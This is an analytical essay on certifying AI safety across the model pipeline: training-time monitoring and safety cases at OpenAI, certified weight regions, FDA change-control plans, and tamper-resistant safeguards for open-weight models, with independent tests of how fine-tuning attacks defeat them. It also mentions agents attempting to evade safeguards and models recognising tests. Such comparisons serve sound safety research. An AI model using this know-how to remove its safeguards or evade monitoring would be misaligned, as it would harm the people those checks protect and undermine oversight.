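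Their criticism of testing only at the end is persuasive, but their comparison with aircraft depends on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. An aerospace engineer can often explain how a particular valve fails and what happens next. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the critique, say that conventional safety analysis relies on causal models like this, and that to their knowledge nobody has proposed an equivalent science for general AI models. A safety case for gpt-oss could have recorded OpenAI's cuts to the biology data as a careful design decision, but only a test showed how little the cuts achieved.

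### OpenAI's requirements for training

In 2026 OpenAI moved some way towards the pipeline view. Its earlier policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), required safeguards before deployment for models that reached High capability. Only models at the next level, Critical, also needed safeguards during development.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, before any release decision. OpenAI responded on 18 August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was holding back its largest planned run. It said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training" and was applying its main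 alignment methods at more stages.

The post is more precise about monitoring than about alignment. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the research, safety and security teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The post gives no comparable figures for alignment, so it is unclear how much evidence of aligned behaviour would be enough to let a run continue.

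OpenAI published more detailed guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

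The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to reply. Several senior managers would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If researchers later discovered a problem, such as a new security flaw, it might invalidate the case even though the weights hadn't changed, so they would need a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once.

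Some of the guidelines address the same problems as the argument from origin. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, track whether models recognise tests, and set limits on such awareness that block further progress if exceeded. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), they should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, including any training data it wrote or answers it graded. That would be a sensible precaution given the subliminal learning results.

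The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had complained of the opposite gap, in safety cases that started at deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) filled part of the gap on 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As more people gain access, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more.

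Later that month the company proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is measured on a single checkpoint, so even a rule about when to continue training would depend partly on checkpoint tests.

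The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same dependence. The developer stopped the model before release, but it did so because the candidate performed poorly when staff tested it.

### Who gets to look inside

Most of this evidence is inside the company. A university lab can download gpt-oss and repeat a test, but it can't read OpenAI's internal dissents or check whether a manager ever used a veto. In September a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' attempts to evade safeguards.

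Access has improved somewhat since then. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. One claim they will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This claim would be hard to settle by testing only the finished model.

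The agreements let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these restrictions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

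This objection is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model either. They have to trust the developer about which checkpoint is running, just as they do about the training. But assessing the training takes more work than assessing a checkpoint, which is one file. Apollo's team will need months to examine a few claims about one company's training.

### Responsibility along the pipeline

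Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models because it makes responsibility simple. On that view, a company would be liable only if its model's guarantees failed. They admit their own view makes responsibility "extremely messy". As a start, they suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor misuse and report it.

In the bank's case, the developer knows how it trained the original model, the bank knows its customers, and a third company may supply the filter. None of them can see the whole pipeline. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explicitly excludes companies that build products on other people's models, so a developer could follow its proposal in full and the bank would still have no safety case of its own.

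Each party could instead certify its own part and state what it assumes about the others. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues want better traceability between upstream and downstream work so that each party can take responsibility for its role. But parts that are safe on their own can still form an unsafe system. Suppose the bank uses two filters and each misses 10% of unsafe answers. If they fail independently, only 1% get past both. If both filters come from the same model and have the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get through, and two suppliers testing their filters separately wouldn't find the problem. Safety engineers call this kind of shared failure a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the idea to assess AI safeguards.

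Open weights cause a more basic difficulty. Someone who downloads a model gets the results of its training, but not the developer's monitoring, account bans or managers with veto power. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that being able to monitor for misuse is a notable advantage of closed models. For an open model, the developer's pipeline can provide evidence about the weights up to the day of release, but whoever deploys the model has to do the rest of the assessment.

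The pipeline view therefore works best for a company that trains a model, runs it on its own servers and lets outsiders inspect the process. Under this view, the bank would need a new assessment of its fine-tuned model, filters and staff, and another whenever one of them changes significantly. Few users of open models could afford that, and the pipeline view includes no rule for which changes are small enough to ignore.

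## The case for certifying a checkpoint together with permitted changes

The bank wants to know which changes it can make to its model without paying for a new assessment. On the permitted-changes view, an evaluator would settle this in advance by certifying a range of changes along with the checkpoint.

An evaluator can define the range of permitted changes mathematically, by proving that every setting of the weights within certain limits meets the requirement. So far this has worked only for small networks and single layers. Alternatively, a developer can describe its planned changes in advance and agree with a regulator on the tests that each one must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses this approach for medical devices.

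### A region of safe weights

The mathematical version is clearest in the work of Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They define an update mechanism M as any procedure that takes the current weights θ and some new data D′ and returns a change to the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning is an example. The mechanism is safe if, for every possible D′,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\,[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, D'), x, y)] \le \delta$$

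Here x is an input and y is its correct answer, both from a fixed population of cases P. The score φ measures failure, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is the highest average failure the developer will accept.

"Every possible D′" includes data that an attacker chose. It also includes an empty dataset, so the original checkpoint has to meet the requirement too. But the definition doesn't require the updated model to perform well on its new task, so a procedure that ignores the data and never changes the weights would count as safe.

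To allow useful updates, the team looks for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region of weight settings that contains the original checkpoint and in which every setting meets the requirement. If all updates end inside the region, the mechanism is safe whatever the data or training method. A region containing only the original checkpoint also qualifies, but certifying it amounts to the fixed-checkpoint view, so the team tries to find the largest region it can prove safe.

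Unlike tests on modified copies, a proof about a whole region puts an upper limit on how bad the worst case inside it can be. But the region depends on the final weights and W_B depends on the attacker's resources, so a modification that takes few resources may move the weights outside the region, while one that takes many may keep them inside it.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a filter counts the abusive words in a post, multiplies the count by a weight w, and flags the post as hate speech if the result is 10 or more. The developer has set w to 2.2, so the filter flags posts with at least five abusive words. In a test set of ten posts, the five hateful ones contain 5, 8, 9, 10 and 12 abusive words, and the five harmless ones contain 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. The filter classifies all ten correctly, which meets the requirement of at most one mistake.

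If w falls below 2, the filter misses the hateful post with five abusive words, and below 1.25 it misses a second hateful post. If w rises to 2.5, the filter wrongly flags the harmless post with four abusive words, and at 5 it wrongly flags a second harmless post. Any weight from 1.25 to just under 5 therefore meets the requirement.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method could not certify this whole range, because it checks each post separately for whether any weight in the range could misclassify it. Between 1.25 and 4.9, some weights miss the five-word post and others flag the four-word post, so the method counts two possible mistakes, even though no single weight makes both. It may therefore reject a good range, but it will never accept a bad one. It could certify 1.25 to 2.4, or 2 to 4.9, since each of these allows only one possible mistake.

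The second range is longer but may be less useful. Suppose a forum whose members swear a lot retrains the filter and gets a weight of 1.5. The forum can use that weight if the developer certified the first range. Under the second range, it has to move the weight to 2, the nearest permitted value, and the filter will then flag exactly the same posts as before the retraining.

### From one weight to a network

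For a network, the team gives every weight its own lower and upper limit. Together these limits form a box around the original checkpoint. To find out what the network could do anywhere in the box, they use a technique called *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. If a weight is within r of a, and the value coming into it is within s of b, then their product is within

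$$|a|s + r|b| + rs$$

of ab. With a weight of 2 ± 0.1 and an incoming value of 3 ± 0.2, this gives a range of 5.28 to 6.72. The true range is 5.32 to 6.72, so the bound is slightly too wide. It is never too narrow.

The calculation carries these ranges through each layer to the scores for the possible answers. It then compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for each wrong one. If the right answer still scores higher, the network gets that case right for every setting of the weights in the box. This takes at most four times as much computing as running the network normally.

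To find a large box T, the team searches for limits that make the following quantity as high as possible:

$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\,(\delta - F(T))$$

F(T) is the average failure according to the bounds, and λ is a penalty that the search adjusts as it runs. While F(T) is above δ, the penalty rises and tightens the limits. Otherwise the box can grow. The search needs a score that changes smoothly, but a count of mistakes jumps from one whole number to the next, so the team instead uses the probability the network gives the right answer. After the search, they calculate the certificate from the actual mistakes.

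*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies similar boxes to reinforcement learning, where the network chooses actions, and also distinguishes the exact requirement from a smooth substitute. In a situation with three safe actions, a score above ¾ on the substitute guarantees that the network meets the exact requirement there, but a network with a lower score may or may not meet it.

As with the filter, the largest box was not the most useful. In an example run that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for learning a new task had appeared early. The search tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output and left the weights that mattered for the next task almost fixed. The team therefore saves several boxes during the search and later picks one that suits the new data.

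### Keeping an update inside the region

Once the box exists, enforcing it is easy. After each training step, a program moves any weight that has passed one of its limits back to that limit. This is called projection, and it works with any training method because it operates only on the resulting weights.

Projection also prevents the gradual drift described earlier, because every later update has to satisfy the same limits as the first. If two derivatives of a model both lie inside the box, a weighted average of them does too, so a hobbyist could merge them without a new test. Even compression by rounding might qualify, since it moves each weight by a limited amount. A distilled student model would not qualify, because it has different weights altogether.

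An outsider with the list of limits could check a derivative much as they would check a hash, by comparing each weight in the file with its permitted range. Unlike the fixed-checkpoint view, this would give the bank a quick way to show that its fine-tuned model still has a valid certificate.

A developer with several requirements can calculate a box for each and keep updates within the overlap. In the filter example, if one requirement allowed 1.25 to 2.4 and another allowed 2 to 4.9, only 2 to 2.4 would remain. Adding requirements can only shrink the overlap and may eventually eliminate it. Developers who kept some of their earlier test data can calculate a new box around the updated weights, which usually gives them more room. This is a new assessment, though it takes fairly little work.

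### How many test cases a certificate needs

The requirement is about the whole population of cases P, but the developer only has a sample. If the sample happens to be easy, the box may look safer than it is. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin from a result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent cases and a chance β of being wrong, the average failure on the sample has to satisfy

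$$F(T) \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 0.039. To certify a failure rate of 5%, a developer can therefore have at most 11 cases in the sample, or about 1.1%, that some setting in the box might get wrong. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.012 and the developer can allow 3.8%. Certifying a failure rate of 1% takes about 15,000 cases, even if the bounds rule out failure on every one of them. With only the ten posts in the filter example, the margin would be 39 percentage points, which is too large for a useful certificate.

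Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. If each case either passes or fails, an exact binomial calculation would allow about 38 failures out of 1,000 instead of 11.

Both calculations assume that the developer fixed the box before drawing the cases. If the search for the box used the same cases, the margin is meaningless, because the search widens the box until those cases are about to fail. The upper limit of 4.9 in the filter example reflects only the ten posts used to find it. None of them was a harmless post with three abusive words, which the filter would wrongly flag at any weight above about 3.3. Such posts may be common, but the original ten would still show only one possible mistake. The developer therefore needs one set of cases for finding the box and a fresh set for certifying it. Keeping the second set out of the model's training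 is not enough if the search has already used it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out, independent cases, but the algorithm they print for their image experiments uses the same dataset for training and for the search. Their certificates apply to new cases only if the final check used different data. Saving several boxes also increases the statistical margin needed. In the language experiments, a search of 700 steps that saved a box every 20 steps would produce 35 boxes. With 1,000 cases, a developer would need a margin of about 0.057 to be 95% sure that all 35 were sound, so those cases could no longer certify a 5% failure rate.

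### What the experiments covered

The team was mainly concerned with forgetting, a network's tendency to get worse at an old task as it learns a new one. In each experiment, the network had to meet a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks.

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. A small network learned the tasks one after another. Every method designed to prevent forgetting worked well when the network was given the pair each digit came from, but accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated when it had to choose among all the digits seen so far. The box method did about as well as the usual alternatives and, unlike most of them, guaranteed a minimum accuracy. In a separate timing test with two tasks, it took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

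The limits could make learning much harder. In a two-task version of the harder setting, a network inside an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. The team then used some data from that task to work out which weights it would need, froze 82.5% of the weights and let the box grow along the rest. Average accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied a lot between runs. This method required the team to know something about the next task before certifying the box. The best result without such data was 39%.

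For photographs, the team used ResNet18, a standard image network, and let only its final part change after the first task. Accuracy was again similar to that of other methods, and consistently better in one of the three settings. The guaranteed minimum there was lower than the accuracy the other methods reached, which is normal for a worst-case figure.

The remaining experiments used language models but never changed them. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a single layer of weights used those numbers to classify the text as hateful or not. The team trained this layer on Jigsaw, a set of online comments, certified a box around it, and retrained it on each of five other hate-speech datasets. They repeated this with embedding models from five developers, including OpenAI and Alibaba. Staying inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset,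 but in other cases the layer matched or beat a baseline without the box. The guaranteed minimum on Jigsaw was often substantial.

They did the same for sentiment analysis. They started with a layer that sorted English reviews into negative, neutral and positive, then retrained it on other languages. With three of the embedding models, the results were close to those of a standard method for preventing forgetting, and occasionally better.

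Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence that such guarantees are possible in real language-model pipelines without losing performance on the new task. This is fair if a classifier built on top of a language model counts as such a pipeline. Many companies use these classifiers, for example to filter what a chatbot says, and a certified range of updates could help them. But the certified part was a single layer, far smaller than even a small chat model.

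### The distance to a chat model

In principle, the method works for a network of any size, but the bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. Suppose one layer produces a value between 1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts that value from itself. The answer is always 0, but interval bound propagation treats the two copies as if they could differ, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Across dozens of layers, errors like this build up until the bounds allow almost any output. The search can then keep the certificate valid only by allowing almost no change to the early layers, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate for a large model might therefore be correct but permit none of the changes the bank wants to make.

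The version they describe also requires that the model's activation functions, the simple operations between layers, never decrease as their input increases. They say that most common activation functions meet this condition and that there are ways around it. Many current language models use functions that don't meet it, such as GELU and SwiGLU, so applying the method to them would take extra work.

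The requirement must also be measurable, which is harder for a chat model than for a classifier. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a chat model writes an answer one token at a time, and a small change in the weights can alter the first word and then everything after it. The bounds would have to cover every answer that any setting in the box might produce, together with a judge's verdict on each. Wan and colleagues found that different judges can give quite different verdicts on the same answers. A developer could certify something narrower, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal, but a model that begins by refusing may still comply later in the same answer.

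Even an ideal certificate would limit only the average failure over P, the developer's chosen population of requests. The guarantee covers hostile changes to the weights but not prompts chosen by an attacker, who will look for requests that fail. The bank's customers may also ask about things that P doesn't contain.

*Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that a language model writes to carry out known rules, acknowledges this kind of limit. A network can be certified even if its rules are wrong, for example because a tax schedule is out of date. It also fails without warning on inputs outside the range that the certificate covers, so the paper recommends distributing the network with a statement of that range and a guard that enforces it.

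The last difficulty is enforcement, because whoever holds the weights can skip the projection. If a developer fine-tunes a closed model on its customers' behalf, it can apply the limits itself and no customer can switch them off. If people download the weights, the developer has to rely on their cooperation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the guarantees could support terms of use for people who fine-tune a model. Such terms might work for the bank, which has regulators and a reputation to worry about, but an anonymous user who wants a model without refusals would ignore them.

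### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

A simpler rule for permitted changes would be to freeze the weights responsible for safe behaviour and let people change everything else. This would need no interval bounds. Several research teams have proposed ways to identify these weights, but the rule works only if a stable set of them exists.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four of the methods on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other models. They ran each method with ten different datasets of harmful requests, then divided the number of model parts it selected with all ten datasets by the number it selected with at least one. A method that found a fixed safety region would score close to 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. The researchers could not reproduce the reported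 results of the fourth method.

Removing the parts that also mattered for ordinary requests reduced the overlap further. For a method that selects individual neurons, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 on one Llama model. This suggests that many of the parts shared across datasets also matter for ordinary requests, so freezing them might make the model harder to adapt.

The measure is strict, because a part identified with nine datasets but not the tenth counts as a disagreement. Freezing could still be useful, since a model may have several sets of weights that each help preserve its refusals. But an evaluator who certified a model on condition that certain weights stayed fixed would have to justify choosing those weights over the ones identified with another dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably identify a stable region.

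### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. This is awkward for software that improves as its maker collects more data. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans under all three of its main routes to market.

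FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The current version (2025) describes the same basic contents.

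Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans from one make of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a second make if the new version finds at least as many tumours in scans held out of training. The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, which guards against gradual drift. If a version fails and the company can't fix the problem, it has to record the failure and leave the change out.

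The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients may qualify, and so may adding a new source of the same kind of input. The FDA will also consider software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for those updates. The guidance isn't legally binding, but an authorised plan is, and a company that departs from its plan could face seizure of its products or a court order.

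Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention medical devices as a possible use for their method. They say planned updates to these devices have to be shown to be safe in advance, but in practice the FDA requires less. It approves the changes and the tests in advance, and the maker then has to test each new version before releasing it but doesn't need to file a new application. For any requirement it covered, a certified region would remove the need for new tests as well. The FDA's approach has the advantage that it doesn't need a mathematical theory of the model, and it could work for a chat model today if people could agree on the tests.

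The bank could write a plan like this for its own chatbot. Each month it might retrain the model on new customer-service records, test it on the same harmful requests with the same judge, and keep the old version if the new model's rate of unsafe responses exceeded the original model's by more than an agreed amount. The change is routine, the product has a narrow purpose, and the bank controls every step.

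The developer of the original model would find it much harder to write a plan that covered the bank and everyone else. The FDA deals with a company that proposes the changes, carries them out and answers for the results. With an open-weight model, the developer would write the plan but strangers would make the changes, for purposes the developer might never have heard of. It could publish a list of permitted changes and a set of tests, but it could not make anyone run the tests.

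## The case for safety that survives any modification

If nobody can supervise what people do with a downloaded model, whatever keeps it safe has to be in the weights and stay there. On the durable-checkpoint view, developers should therefore build models that remain safe after other people change them. A bank could fine-tune such a model without a new safety assessment, and a criminal who tried to retrain it for harm would fail.

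Casper and colleagues report that users have produced thousands of open-weight text models by fine-tuning specifically to disable safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) argue that developers have a legal reason to prevent this, because releasing a model that anyone can easily turn to harmful ends may breach their duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, go further and call models that people can retrain for harm "fundamentally unsafe", however good their safeguards are at release.

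### How much a model should survive

Claims that safeguards are durable vary in strength. The weakest is that the safeguards survive accidental damage, such as from the bank's fine-tuning on harmless customer records. A stronger claim is that they survive a deliberate attack by someone with a stated amount of computing power, data and skill, and the strongest is that they survive any modification.

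No model can meet the strongest standard. Anyone can overwrite a model's weights with those of a harmful model of the same architecture, and the result then owes nothing to the original. In the earlier notation, if the budget B is unlimited, then for every checkpoint θ

$$W_\infty(\theta) = \max_{\theta'} R(\theta')$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain θ, so all checkpoints are equally bad by this measure.

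Researchers who work on durability therefore limit the attacks they expect a safeguard to survive. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large share of the computing power used in pretraining, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. The right limit also depends on which other models are available. If an attacker knows of an equally capable model without safeguards that is free to download, a durable model does little to stop them.

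A durable model also has to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model highly resistant by overwriting its weights with noise. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues set four conditions that rule out such solutions. Harmful training should take more steps than the attacker can carry out, and this should hold for harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build the defence. The model should keep its ordinary abilities and remain about as easy to train on harmless tasks as it was before. The bank would care most about this last condition, because a model that nobody can adapt is of little use to it.

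### Training against attacks

Ordinary safety training doesn't last because it changes too little. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model learned in pretraining. Further training can remove the wrapper and bring those abilities back. More safety training of the same kind doesn't help. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model extra training on refusals and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples, it ended up as harmful as a model without the extra training.

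Tamirisa and colleagues' method, called TAR, rehearses the attack instead. In each round of training, a program simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how harmful the resulting copy is. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will do less damage. The aim is to minimise

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\,[H(a(\theta))] + \lambda_2\, G(\theta)$$

Here a is an attack from a set A that the developer chose, a(θ) is the attacked copy, and H measures how harmful that copy is. G measures how much worse the model has become on harmless text, and the two λs set the balance between H and G. TAR therefore lowers the average harm from the attacks in A, whereas W_B concerns the worst attack within the budget, which may not be in A.

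The results depended heavily on the training objective. When the team trained the model to maximize the simulated attacker's error, it learned to make the error rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. When they trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step. The team tested TAR with up to 26 attacks, many of them unlike those in training, and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps.

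Rosati, Wehner and colleagues developed RepNoise, a method that changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. It trains the model until harmful text produces something close to random noise in every layer, which leaves less information for an attacker to use in retraining the model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10,000 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 0.05 to more than 0.7, but with RepNoise the score stayed at 0.13 or below. Training the model only to do badly on harmful text did not withstand strong attacks, probably because it left the representations intact.

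SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), tries to make harmful training backfire. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain its objective in terms of gradients, which record how the model's error changes with each weight. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. One small step of harmful training moves the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the step size. The error on ordinary examples then changes by about

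$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients of the attacker's loss and the ordinary error point in opposing directions. Training that lowers the attacker's loss then raises the ordinary error, which damages the model. This is only reliable for a small step from the released weights, because both gradients change as the weights change.

SEAM seems to have little downside for ordinary users. *Self-Destructive Language Model* reports that a model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the protected model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original. It did slightly better than the original on a test of following instructions. On this evidence, the bank could still adapt the model to its records.

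### A model that never learned

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM are applied to models that have already learned from dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to keep the material out of pretraining. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions.

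To build the filter, the team had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this search, and the strict filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase of pretraining to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9% to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

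The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the public version of this test without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. To correct for this, the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the options together.

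They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas existing safety training, by the team's account, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material. This second result may be more useful to someone like the bank, which has no wish to undo a safeguard.

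O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were much weaker than leading ones of similar size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the public threat questions. The filters also removed a good deal of harmless text, which the team acknowledges could have effects that standard tests miss.

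Filtering information out of a model's training data offers little protection when the user supplies that information in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

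O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which a model might find and combine many documents. A model that lacks knowledge of the field might well be worse at that, just as people are worse at searching in fields they don't know, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

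Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for inclinations. To explain a laboratory method, a model needs precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, whereas it can insult a customer or agree to a harmful request without any special facts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. OpenAI's cuts to the gpt-oss data had only a small effect, which suggests that the details of the filter matter even for knowledge.

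The team also asks whether 10,000 steps is enough. Its own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. The researchers have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material. The harmless documents and questions used in the tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous equivalents might be harder to assemble. The researchers leave open how much an attacker with poorer data could achieve.

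### What independent tests found

The developers of a defence usually choose which attacks to test it against. *TamperBench* reports much less encouraging results from a common set of attacks. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether an answer complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was.

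All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Of these five, TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12, but even before any attack the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

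The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against weaker attackers. In one test, the attacker had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. Booster, a defence the researchers had tuned for this attack, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced a Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left scores of at least 0.82. These methods may therefore help against carelessness or an attacker who makes little effort, although even there the benefit varied from model to model.

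*TamperBench* covers refusals but not defences based on ignorance. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested both kinds of defence on the biology questions. They counted how many training steps each model needed to reach 60% accuracy, and varied how far each step moved the weights. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest step sizes reported for each model.

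| Model | Accuracy before training | Smallest steps | Largest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Below 60% after 510 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | Below 60% after 510 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strict filter | 41% | Below 60% after 510 | 126 |

A researcher who tried only the smallest steps would have concluded that all three defences worked. TAR went only from 29% to 31% after 510 of those steps, but it failed after 66 of the largest ones. The smallest steps for Deep Ignorance were ten times as large as for the others, so the smallest-step column doesn't rank the three defences fairly.

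The figure of 126 steps for Deep Ignorance is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 reported by its developers, O'Brien and colleagues. The tests differed, and the scoring may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that a model could guess, so a model that only learned to exploit the format would have gained less in their test. Deep Ignorance still took about 12 times as many steps as the ordinary Llama model, though the two started from different base models. Its advantage over other methods may be real, but a buyer can learn very little from the absolute number of steps.

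Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks raised success rates against models protected by TAR or SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that defences built in before release may share limits against attackers who adapt to them. The test results fit this but can't show whether a better method is possible.

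### Why some models are slow to train

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues approach that question through *curvature*. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where each position is a setting of the model's weights and the height is its error. Curvature is how sharply the slope changes. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step overshoots and lands high on the opposite side, so the walker has to take short steps even when the way out is along the gently sloping floor.

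A simple case shows the effect on speed. Suppose the error depends on two quantities, u and v:

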